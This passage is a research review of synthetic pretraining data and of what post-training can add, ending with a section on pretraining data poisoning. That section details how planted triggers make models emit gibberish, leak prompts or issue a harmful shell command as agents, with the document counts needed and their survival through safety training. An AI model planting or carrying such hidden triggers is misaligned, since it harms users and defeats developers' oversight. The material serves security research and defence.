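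Stern and colleagues' objection about initialisation is harder to dismiss. In their experiments, changing the starting weights improved the baseline by more than the automata did. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the initialisation. They also used one learning rate for all models up to three billion parameters, while Stern and colleagues searched for a good rate for each method. Training on brackets can help more when the baseline is poorly tuned. There is no evidence that Yamaguchi and colleagues' baseline was poorly tuned, but no experiment rules it out.

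The third objection concerns the natural-text control, in which Yamaguchi and colleagues reset the optimiser after the first 500 steps, as they did in the bracket runs. Such a reset had made Stern and colleagues' own control worse, though they don't say by how much.

The reset could have weakened the control slightly, but it can't account for the gain from brackets. The three-billion-parameter baseline on Marin gained 3.7 points between 21 and 42 billion tokens, so an extra billion tokens of text at that stage should add 0.2 or 0.3 points. The control gained 0.2 points at this size, close to what an uninterrupted run should give, while the model trained on brackets gained 1.3. That model also beat the baseline without a first stage, which had no reset.

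Part of this dispute could be settled without new training. Yamaguchi and colleagues have released their model checkpoints, so anyone can measure loss on held-out text and check whether it fell as benchmark scores rose. Testing the role of initialisation would require new runs. It would be enough to train one-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, with and without brackets, under two or three initialisation schemes, with the learning rate tuned for each scheme and at least three seeds. If the gain in benchmark scores disappeared with the best baseline, Stern and colleagues' explanation would extend to these results.

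### Grammar or retrieval

Hu and colleagues had argued that brackets give a model a head start on grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, and with verbatim retrieval, in which a list of nouns appears twice in a passage. Averaging their results over all 12 combinations of size and text mixture gives these changes from the baseline:

| First stage | Ten benchmarks | BLiMP | Loss in the retrieval test |
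|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.2 points | +0.7 points | −0.055 nats |
| Natural text | +0.1 points | +0.6 points | −0.015 nats |

Training on brackets improved grammar scores barely more than training on additional natural text did. But it lowered loss in the retrieval test in all 12 combinations, and by more on average than the control did. Similarly, some of the largest and most consistent gains on the ten benchmarks were on LAMBADA, ReCoRD and HellaSwag, where the answer depends on the preceding passage. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that brackets teach a model to retrieve information from far back in the text.

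BLiMP scores were also very unstable during training. On C4, the 500-million-parameter bracket model was 1.1 points ahead of the baseline at step 10,000 but averaged 0.6 points behind over the second half of training. In half of the 12 combinations, whether brackets helped at all depended on whether the score came from the final checkpoint or the average. Hu and colleagues reported a gain of 0.8 points after 10,000 steps on C4, which is well within these swings. In the longest run on C4, the bracket model finished 15.5 points behind on BLiMP but 1.6 points ahead on the other benchmarks, so whatever improved those benchmarks was not what BLiMP measures.

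This is good evidence against the grammatical explanation, but the evidence for retrieval is weaker. Following Hu and colleagues, Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged the loss over the whole passage, including the first appearance of the list, when there is nothing to retrieve yet. A model that had become better at predicting English, but no better at retrieval, would also score better.

The retrieval gains also don't track the benchmark gains closely. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between the two is only about 0.2. For the comparison that Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated with three seeds, the results were:

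| Seed | Ten benchmarks | Loss in the retrieval test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.9 points | −0.073 nats |
| 2 | +1.9 points | +0.014 nats |
| 3 | +1.7 points | −0.040 nats |

With the second seed, retrieval became slightly worse, but the benchmarks improved as much as with the first. Although the measure is noisy, this suggests that better retrieval was not the main cause of the higher scores.

It is also unclear why crossing brackets should teach retrieval. Predicting them only requires counting the open brackets, not matching each closing bracket to its opening bracket, as Yamaguchi and colleagues say a model must. In Jiang and colleagues' small models, crossing brackets barely helped with recall. Stern and colleagues designed their lookup data for retrieval, but it didn't lower loss more reliably than brackets did. That result comes from smaller models and a different measure, so it doesn't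 refute the retrieval explanation, but it also doesn't support Yamaguchi and colleagues' advice to design data around retrieval.

The released checkpoints would allow a better test here too. Researchers could subtract the loss on the list's first appearance from the loss on its second, which would remove any general improvement in predicting English. They could also switch off the attention heads that copy from earlier text and see whether the bracket model's lead on the benchmarks disappears. To test the question of design, they could train a three-billion-parameter model on Stern and colleagues' lookup data with Yamaguchi and colleagues' method. If the benefit comes from retrieval, this data should do at least as well as brackets.

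### Learned structure or better starting weights

Another possibility is that training on brackets teaches a model nothing specific and only leaves its weights at sizes that let it learn faster. Wu and colleagues got three fifths of the benefit of Set from weight statistics alone when they fine-tuned a small model on limited data. Lee and colleagues trained on billions of tokens of text, and found that weight statistics gave only about 4% of the gain from automata.

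This suggests that weight statistics matter less as training on text gets longer. The natural-text control is consistent with this, since its weights also had 500 steps to move away from their random starting sizes, yet it brought almost no gain. However, brackets could change the weights differently than text does, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test this.

Stern and colleagues discard the embeddings after training on brackets or automata. Yamaguchi and colleagues write the brackets as ordinary numbers and keep the embedding table, which is also the output layer in their models, so bracket training changes the embeddings before the model has read any text. Some of the gain in the larger models could come from this change, since Stern and colleagues' reproduction showed that the starting size of the embeddings can matter more than the automata. No experiment has tested this. Lee and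 colleagues discarded the embeddings and still found gains, but this evidence is mixed because they used the same large embeddings that Stern and colleagues later criticised.

Both possibilities could be checked with four versions of a bracket-trained model:

1. all weights as they are
2. all weights except the embeddings, which start again from random values
3. only the embeddings, with everything else random
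4. all weights, shuffled within each layer so that only their sizes survive

If the fourth version kept most of the gain, the gain could be explained without learned structure. If the third version kept most of it, the benefit would come from the embeddings rather than from anything the attention layers had learned. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 1,136 GPU-hours for a run with three billion parameters and 21 billion tokens, so the experiment would be feasible at 500 million parameters, even with several seeds.

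### Why Set helped in one study and did damage in another

The sharpest conflict between any two studies concerns Set. Jiang and colleagues found that it helped with both English and code. With three billion parameters, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it lowered the average benchmark score by 7.2 points, and the score fell on all four text mixtures. The other abstract tasks had similar effects to one another:

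| First stage | Ten benchmarks | BLiMP | Loss in the retrieval test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues' explanation is that brackets and automata require retrieval, meaning that a model must find a specific earlier position, while Set only requires it to record which tokens it has seen. This is doubtful, because a model also has to find its place in the original list to write the next item of a deduplicated list. In Jiang and colleagues' recall test, attention layers trained on Set raised accuracy from 11% to 89%, so Set can teach retrieval, at least to a small model.

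The two groups also used Set in very different ways:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model on general web text | 124 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Amount of Set data | 2–20 million tokens | about 1.05 billion tokens |
| Sequence length | at most 128 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | only the deduplicated list | all tokens |
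| Embeddings after Set | replaced with random ones | kept |
| Measure of success | perplexity | benchmark scores |

The most striking difference is the amount of abstract data. Jiang and colleagues saw clear gains with 2–4 million tokens, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used at least 250 times as much. Jiang and colleagues also found that Set helped most with web text when a model had learned Set only moderately well, and that the layers outside attention could become too specialised and interfere with recall. A plausible inference is that a billion tokens of Set make this specialisation so strong that later training on text can't easily undo it.

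Dose alone can't explain the result, because brackets and automata helped at the same dose. Set may be easier to overlearn because it uses the same rule in every sequence, but so do crossing brackets. Keeping the embeddings isn't harmful in itself, since models trained on the other tasks kept theirs without harm. Shinnick and colleagues also kept the embeddings and output layer after training on Stack, and the training still helped with later questions. Like Jiang and colleagues, they used short inputs of 128 tokens and counted only the model's answers towards the loss.

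Which numbers count towards the loss may therefore matter. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' version, each document contains 2,048 numbers drawn from only 999 values, so the deduplicated list can't be longer than 999. More than half of each document is the original random list, which the model is still trained to predict. Hu and colleagues had found that training first on random integers left a model worse off than having no first stage. The same could have happened here, although crossing brackets are also partly random and did no harm.

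The models trained on Set were also erratic. On SmolLM3, they averaged 8.0 points below the baseline, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across checkpoints. On OLMo3, they averaged 3.9 points below it, with a standard deviation of 7.3. For crossing brackets at the same size, the standard deviation was never above 1.2. These swings suggest that training repeatedly became unstable and recovered, which a lower learning rate might have prevented. Each result comes from a single run, so it is too early to conclude that Set harms large models generally.

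The first experiment to try is Yamaguchi and colleagues' procedure with Jiang and colleagues' version of Set, which uses a few million tokens, short sequences, and a loss computed only on the answer. If that removed the harm, changing one setting at a time would show which setting had caused it. A 500-million-parameter model would be enough, provided the original version of Set also does harm at that size.

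Researchers could also choose programs by testing them instead of predicting from theory which will help. *PRECOCIAL* searches over programs that generate training data and scores each by how well a network trained on its output performs later. But the conflicting results on Set suggest that such a search should vary the amount of data as well as the program. The same program might help after a few million tokens and do harm after a billion, so one that looks harmful might only have been used too much.

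## The view that post-training can only draw on what pretraining supplied

In the experiments on brackets, lists and automata, models were usually trained on a large body of natural text after the generated data. Nobody knows everything in a collection of web pages, so it is hard to tell which stage gave a model a particular skill. Some researchers avoid this problem by controlling the whole corpus, often by generating it with a program. They know exactly what the model was trained on, and they can test the effect of one component by training a second model without it and comparing the two.

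Researchers have planted synthetic behaviours in pretraining data to study what post-training can add. On one view, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can only select, strengthen or hide what the model learned in pretraining. If so, developers have to decide before pretraining ends what a model will need. Post-training might also hide a planted behaviour without removing it.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

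In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence. Because the people don't exist, a model can't have been trained on questions about them anywhere else.

Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also read. One of the invented people is Anya Briar Forger, and her biography gives the facts in this order:

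`Anya Briar Forger → October 2, 1996 → Princeton → MIT → Communications → Meta Platforms → Menlo Park`

After pretraining, the model could continue such a biography almost perfectly. But if it had seen only one version of each biography, fine-tuning did not teach it to answer questions like "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"

The order of the facts explains why. By the time the model has to predict "Meta Platforms", it has read Anya's name, birth date and birth city. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities make about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city almost always identify a person. The model can therefore predict her employer from "born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton" without connecting it to her name, which is all the question gives.

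To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal vectors. It identified a person's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the biography named the employer. When pretraining included five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person, the classifier was nearly always right before the model had read any of the facts. Shuffling sometimes puts the employer straight after the name, so the model has to predict it from the name alone.

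The table shows how often the model answered correctly about people who were not in its question training.

| Pretraining data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five biographies, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography, with questions mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

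Even the 9.7% comes mostly from birth dates, which contribute 5.5 points to the average over six facts. The model got 33% of birth dates right because they always came directly after the name.

A larger model and more passes over the biographies did not help. When Allen-Zhu and Li let fine-tuning change all the weights, the model answered almost perfectly about the people in its fine-tuning data but still failed on the others. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additions, improved accuracy only slightly, so the failure was not simply due to fine-tuning erasing the facts.

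The last row of the table complicates the explanation, because its biographies were as repetitive as those in the first row, yet including questions about half of the people during pretraining was enough. Timing may not be the only difference, since questions made up 80% of the entries in the mixed data. The model also learned in an unusual order, first picking up facts from the questions and answers and then connecting them to the biographies.

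In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 new people, with five varied biographies each, to the pretraining data. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the new people, yet its accuracy on questions about the original group, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. So the varied biographies taught the model a general habit of attaching facts to names, which it then applied to people it had read about in only one form. Adding Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

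These results are strong evidence that question-and-answer fine-tuning can't reorganise badly stored facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the biographies and treats varied wording as essential for the same reason. But the fine-tuning data never restated the untested people's facts, so the experiment doesn't rule out that another kind of later training, such as a stage with reworded biographies, might repair the storage. In practice the problem should mainly affect rare facts, since the web already repeats well-known ones in many forms. The rephrased web pages that Nvidia and others add to pretraining provide more variation.

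### Learning to correct mistakes

The skill of correcting one's own mistakes is a better test of what fine-tuning can add than knowledge of facts. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated school mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. An earlier part (2024) had used these problems to show that models can solve school mathematics without memorising templates or seeing the answers in advance.

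In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios is the sum of these two numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small, so 17 + 13 gives 7. The number of school daypacks in a film studio depends on this result. A solution that starts by calculating the number of those daypacks has skipped a step, which is the most common mistake models make on these problems.

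For the correction data, the program sometimes inserts the start of a step that can't be calculated yet, then a marker that cancels it, then the correct step. Ye and colleagues trained models with these insertions at various rates and compared them with a model trained only on perfect solutions. The results below are for a rate of 20%. The last column covers problems with 23 operations, from a family whose training problems had at most 15.

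| Training | Average accuracy | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect solutions only | 91.8% | 77.7% |
| Corrections in pretraining | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Perfect solutions, then corrections with the smallest LoRA | 85.2% | 63.3% |
| Perfect solutions, then corrections with the best LoRA | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| Perfect solutions, then corrections with all weights trained | 96.9% | 88.3% |

The first two models trained on the same number of tokens. Because the corrected solutions are longer, the second model saw fewer problems, but it still did better. LoRA gave at most a small gain, even when it ran for about as long as pretraining, and the smallest version made the model worse.

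Training all the weights worked, but it took as many tokens of correction data as the original pretraining, so this model trained on twice as much data in total. When Ye and colleagues trained another model on the same total amount of data, with corrections included from the start, it did about equally well. They call the late version continued pretraining and recommend including corrections early, since adding them later takes at least as much training. This is good practical advice, but the result also shows that a model can learn the skill after pretraining, so the earlier failure came from using LoRA.

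Other skills need much less. With a tiny change to its embeddings, a model trained only on perfect solutions could tell with 99% accuracy whether the next step was ready to calculate. But a check of this kind caught only about 60% of the model's own mistakes. When Ye and colleagues used it to make the model retry doubtful steps, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Pretraining on perfect solutions had given the model most of what it needed to detect errors in general, but had not taught it how to recover from them.

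Models trained on mistakes still rarely made them. At a 20% insertion rate, they cancelled fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, even on long problems. A correct step was more likely than a mistake at every point in the training data, so a model that favours likely continuations seldom produces a mistake. A pattern that is common in pretraining data can therefore be rare in the model's output.

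### A thin change over an old skill

Fine-tuning might also remove a skill, or only seem to. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested which happens in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using models whose skills they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, which turns a short program directly into transformer weights, and trained others on strings generated from a formal grammar, with tokens at the start of each string specifying the task.

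One task was counting. Suppose a model can count the letter a, and fine-tuning rewards it for counting b instead. In every string used for fine-tuning, b appears exactly three more times than a:

`a b b a b b b`

The right answer is 5. The model could learn to count b, but there is an easier way, which is to count a as before and add 3. If $f(x)$ is the old count, the fine-tuned model computes

$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + 3 .$$

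Fine-tuning has left the old skill $f$ intact and added only $g$, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. The shortcut gives 5 instead of the correct 1 on `a a b`.

Jain and colleagues report that fine-tuning usually produced small changes of this kind. Removing a few weights or neurons often brought the old skill back, and a simple classifier could still read the old answer from the model's internal vectors. A few steps of further training on the pretraining data also restored the skill. They found a similar effect in language models trained on simple stories. They warn that a developer could accidentally undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on something unrelated.

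The quick recovery is good evidence that fine-tuning had left much of the skill in place. But Jain and colleagues deliberately studied gentle fine-tuning, with a learning rate often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, and designed some of the fine-tuning data to include a shortcut. Longer training at a higher rate, on data without the shortcut, might overwrite the old skill.

### How reinforcement learning picks one format

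Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces, though it seems more likely to add something new because the model tries out its own answers instead of copying examples.

Suppose a model answers in several formats. Format $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of its answers and is correct with probability $a_i$. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model keeps its correct answers and learns to reproduce their mixture. The new shares are

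$$p_i' = \frac{p_i a_i}{\sum_j p_j a_j} .$$

A format that starts at 0% remains there in every round. If one format is twice as accurate as another, its odds relative to the other double each round, so it overtakes the other after two rounds even if it starts at 28% and the other starts at 62%.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) observed a shift of this kind in models they had pretrained themselves. The pretraining data combined mathematical documents with up to three sets of questions and model-written answers. Each set had a recognisable answer format: short Python programs in TinyGSM, a different style of code in OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary prose in OpenMathInstruct2. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

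A model with 150 million parameters initially gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. Within one pass over the problems, nearly all of its answers were in the TinyGSM style, which was the more accurate one. Most runs went this way, but the formula doesn't predict all of them. When pretraining contained twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, the model settled on that style instead, although it was less accurate at the start, and the final accuracy was lower. Models with a billion parameters tended to end up answering in prose, even when it was rarer and less accurate than TinyGSM at first. The formula treats accuracy as fixed, but a model can improve at one format faster than at another.

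The training settings partly determined whether the other formats disappeared. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. When Zhao and colleagues made this penalty ten times stronger, the model kept some of its prose answers and reached about the same accuracy. With the weaker penalty, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts fell slightly towards the end of training, as the answers became less varied.

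The models also learned more than which format to use. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, which has harder problems. One pretrained on TinyGSM without the other two sets improved only from 4.8% to 9.6%. The largest gains came in models whose pretraining data included problems similar to those in MATH-500, so the benefit of reinforcement learning still depended on pretraining.

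### The minimum exposure that reinforcement learning needs

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied how much a model must already have learned for reinforcement learning to amplify it. To control this, they generated every problem with a program. Each problem has a chosen number of arithmetic operations and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and the same calculation can appear in any setting.

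Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. In one experiment, the pretraining data included problems with 2 to 20 operations in setting A, but only the simplest problems, with 2 operations, in setting B. They varied how many of these simple problems the data contained. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems of all lengths, half of them in setting B.

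| Share of setting B in pretraining | Result of reinforcement learning in setting B |
|---|---|
| None | Failed |
| 0.1% | Failed |
| 1% | Worked, even on problems with 20 operations |

The models had never seen a long problem in setting B during pretraining. A few easy examples were enough for them to combine setting B with the long calculations they had learned in setting A. Without those examples, they learned almost nothing from 100,000 problems in setting B.

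A likely reason is that the model almost never earned a reward. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used compares several attempts at the same problem, and their cost estimate assumes six. If all six fail, there is no better attempt to learn from. The following probabilities are for independent attempts:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 6 | At least one success in 128 |
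|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 72% |
| 10% | 47% | almost 100% |

A model with a 10% chance of success gets useful feedback on about half of the problems, while one with a 0.01% chance gets almost no useful feedback. The easy examples in pretraining probably helped the model solve short problems often enough to start earning rewards, and it could then work up to longer ones.

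The minimum in this experiment lies between 0.1% and 1%, but it isn't a general constant. If the shares refer to tokens, that is 10 million to 100 million tokens of setting B. It is unclear whether the share or the total amount matters. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 20 billion tokens, which might be plenty. A model that had read many other settings might also need fewer examples of a new one.

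In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model only on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in this range made the model's first attempt correct more often but did not increase the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations increased that share for longer problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. So reinforcement learning can extend a skill beyond the range covered in pretraining, provided the model sometimes solves the problems it practises on.

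Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Studies that found no new ability had mostly tested mathematics and coding problems that pretraining already covered well, while those that found gains had used tasks that it barely covered. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from small models and one kind of problem.

They also tried midtraining, with up to a billion tokens of problems with 11 to 14 operations. With the same compute, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Developers can therefore supply some of the missing preparation after the main stage of pretraining. Those who mainly want reliable answers to problems like those in midtraining should use most of the compute there, while harder problems benefit from more reinforcement learning.

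### A limit of post-training or of the methods tried

Post-training can add abilities that pretraining did not supply. Ye and colleagues taught a model to correct its mistakes by training all of its weights on enough data, and Zhang and colleagues extended a model's range with reinforcement learning. But the evidence suggests that light post-training mostly draws on what the model already has, and that adding a missing ability later can take far more training than including a small amount of relevant data during pretraining would have.

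The stronger view becomes true by definition if its defenders reply that training every weight on as much data as before is really more pretraining. The boundaries between stages are already loose; *ExpRL* (2026), for example, includes reinforcement learning in midtraining. It is more useful to ask how many examples the later stage contains, which weights it changes and how high its learning rate is.

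The experiments don't yet separate these factors from timing. For the biographies, one could continue training the failed model on reworded versions and count how many it needs before it can answer questions. For the new setting, one could pretrain a model without any examples of setting B, then train it on 100 million tokens of them before repeating the reinforcement learning. If this worked as well as spreading the same examples through pretraining, the model would need them before reinforcement learning but not during pretraining.

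A second set of runs could still omit the examples and increase only the amount of reinforcement learning. The failures at 0% and 0.1% occurred when reinforcement learning was limited to 200,000 problems. With more training, a model with a very small chance of success might eventually earn enough rewards to improve, especially if it started with the easiest problems, but no amount of training would help a model that could never produce a correct answer.

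Post-training might hide a planted behaviour or make it disappear. Jain and colleagues' work suggests that gentle fine-tuning can hide a behaviour but leave it easy to restore. Zhao and colleagues' work suggests that reinforcement learning can unintentionally make a response so rare that it no longer appears. Neither group planted a behaviour and tested it after full assistant training, so direct experiments are needed to find out whether a scripted trigger survives that training.

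## Scripted triggers planted in pretraining and what survives post-training

Several groups have directly tested whether a planted behaviour survives assistant training by pretraining models on text in which a fixed response, such as meaningless characters, always follows a fixed phrase. They call the phrase a trigger and the resulting behaviour a backdoor. Most of these researchers work on security and worry about data poisoning, in which an outsider posts altered documents on the web and a developer unknowingly trains on them. Their experiments also show how much of a narrow lesson from pretraining remains after assistant training.

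### Measuring with and without the trigger

A trigger makes it easy to measure whether a planted behaviour persists, because researchers can include the trigger in a prompt or leave it out. They compare how often a model gives the planted response to similar prompts with and without the trigger. Making this comparison before and after post-training shows how much of the behaviour the later training removed. A control model trained without the altered documents shows whether those documents caused the response. If the control never gives it, and the altered model gives it to 90% of prompts with the trigger and none without, the altered documents must be the cause. Planted dispositions that need no trigger are harder to isolate.

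Meaningless text is a convenient response to plant because researchers can measure it during pretraining. Even a base model can produce it, and a program can recognise it by its high perplexity under a language model. Most other behaviours only show up in conversation, which a base model has not yet learned, so a low score before post-training has sometimes meant only that the model didn't know the format. In other cases, the score was low after post-training because the model had never learned the behaviour.

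### Four behaviours at 0.1% of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of this kind to cover both pretraining and post-training. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied reinforcement learning.) They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Altered documents made up 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, and planted only one behaviour in each model. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

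| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Replying with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Survived, except in the smallest model |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

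The gibberish behaviour survived post-training best, and without the trigger the altered models were indistinguishable from clean ones. In the test of the prompt-repeating behaviour, altered models with more than a billion parameters revealed more of their prompts than clean models given a handwritten request designed to extract the prompt, but the smallest of the altered models revealed less.

Zhang and colleagues count a behaviour as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, so their finding that three of four behaviours survived is weaker than it sounds. For products and facts, they compared the probabilities of two prepared answers instead of checking what the model wrote.

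Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had not reliably learned the harmful-request behaviour even before safety training, since it requires coherent answers to harmful requests. The trigger did change these models' replies, but often into incoherent text. The low score for this behaviour therefore does not show whether post-training can remove such a behaviour, although the 2024 preprint of the paper describes it as failing to persist through safety training.

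Zhang and colleagues tried lower doses only for the gibberish trigger. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived at 0.001%, or a million tokens. They do not claim that it survived at the lowest dose, 0.0001%. The study does not show how low the dose could go for the other behaviours.

### A number of documents instead of a share of the corpus

All of these models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether what matters is the number of altered documents or their share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents through the data to plant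 a trigger that makes a model output gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. With three seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

Planting the trigger took more than 100 documents at every model size, and 250 were enough. Souly and colleagues count the trigger as successful if it raises the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 in every case.

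The altered documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For a model with $P$ parameters and 20 tokens of text per parameter, their share of the corpus is

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20P} = \frac{21{,}000}{P}.$$

| Parameters | Tokens of text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
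| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

The largest model needed no more than 250 documents, but it would have needed more than 5,000 if success depended on their share of the training data. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, like the one Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 250 such documents would make up about 0.000002%. No experiment has tested whether they would still be enough at that scale.

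For a model of a given size, the gibberish response appeared after about the same number of altered documents whether the run used half or double the clean text. This makes it less likely that the count stayed constant across model sizes by coincidence. Such a coincidence was possible because larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have happened to cancel out the effect of their extra clean text.

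The number of poisoned documents needed is only roughly constant across model sizes, though. In Anthropic's charts for the study, the smallest model responded later than the others when each was given 250 documents, and its perplexity ended up about 240 higher, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest.

Souly and colleagues also resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of altered examples from 0.1% to 5%, and whether the trigger worked again depended mainly on how many altered examples the model had seen. When they planted a trigger by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of altered examples needed.

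The earlier dose results also fit the 2025 study. The gibberish trigger clearly survived with a million altered tokens but not with 100,000, and in the 2025 study, the minimum for learning it was between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000. The comparison is only a rough check because the two studies used different models and tested them at different stages.

The rule doesn't extend to every effect of bad data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when part of the pretraining data is corrupted. The increase depends on the share $\epsilon$ of corrupted tokens, roughly as $C\epsilon^a$. The difference may arise because a model can learn a trigger as a separate exception, whereas its perplexity on clean text reflects all its training data.

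### What the 250-document study left open

Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on persistence as inconclusive. In simpler tests with the German trigger, they continued pretraining the Pythia model on clean text, and its response to the trigger slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the altered examples had been spread across batches, but they tried too few spacings to reveal a pattern. In one run, the model quickly stopped responding to similar phrases, while its response to the exact trigger faded slowly. Further training can therefore make a planted behaviour more specific to its trigger, and so harder to discover by accident.

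Fine-tuning the Pythia model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, reduced the planted response almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the trigger had been planted by fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%. But this test makes removal easier, because every example directly opposes the planted response. A developer who doesn't know what an outsider has planted can't choose examples this well.

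It is also unclear whether a few hundred documents could plant something more complicated than gibberish or a change of language. Anthropic says that writing insecure code and evading safety training were harder to plant in earlier work. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication with a model larger than 13 billion parameters.

### A harmful command after full agent training

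In October 2026, a different group from the one that studied brackets published a follow-up with smaller models but a more complex behaviour and more realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from altered documents. They then trained the models as command-line agents with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to issue a particular harmful command when the trigger appeared.

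The two triggers were a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text and a company's name in a file path, which can occur naturally in a user's request. The table shows the percentage of prompts containing the trigger for which the model gave the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three seeds.

| Parameters | Rare string, after fine-tuning | Rare string, after all stages | File path, after fine-tuning | File path, after all stages |
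|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.1% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 4.0% | 55.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.5% | 92.0% | 92.7% |

Clean models never gave the command, and the altered models almost never gave it without the trigger. The altered models also matched the clean models' scores on ordinary tasks, so normal testing would not have revealed the problem.

Measuring success over 32 attempts makes the behaviour look more reliable than it is. On a single attempt, the largest model gave the command 50.9% of the time when the trigger was the file path and 1.8% of the time when it was the rare string. The 32-attempt measure still matters for security because a deployed agent may encounter the same trigger many times.

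Before post-training, the largest model's average for the file path was 30%. It rose to 92% after fine-tuning on clean data. That data can't have taught the model the harmful command, so the rise most likely came from learning the format an agent uses to give commands. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed little. These results came from documents that stated the rule as a fact. Documents that showed it in sample conversations were much less effective, reaching 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string in the largest model.

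With 250 documents, the command never appeared after post-training in any of five runs. This doesn't outright contradict the earlier study, because the behaviour here was more complex and the documents were shorter. They averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held only 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as in the earlier study. But length can't be the whole explanation, because 2,500 documents, totalling 500,000 tokens, brought the rate for the rare string to only 1.4% in the largest model.

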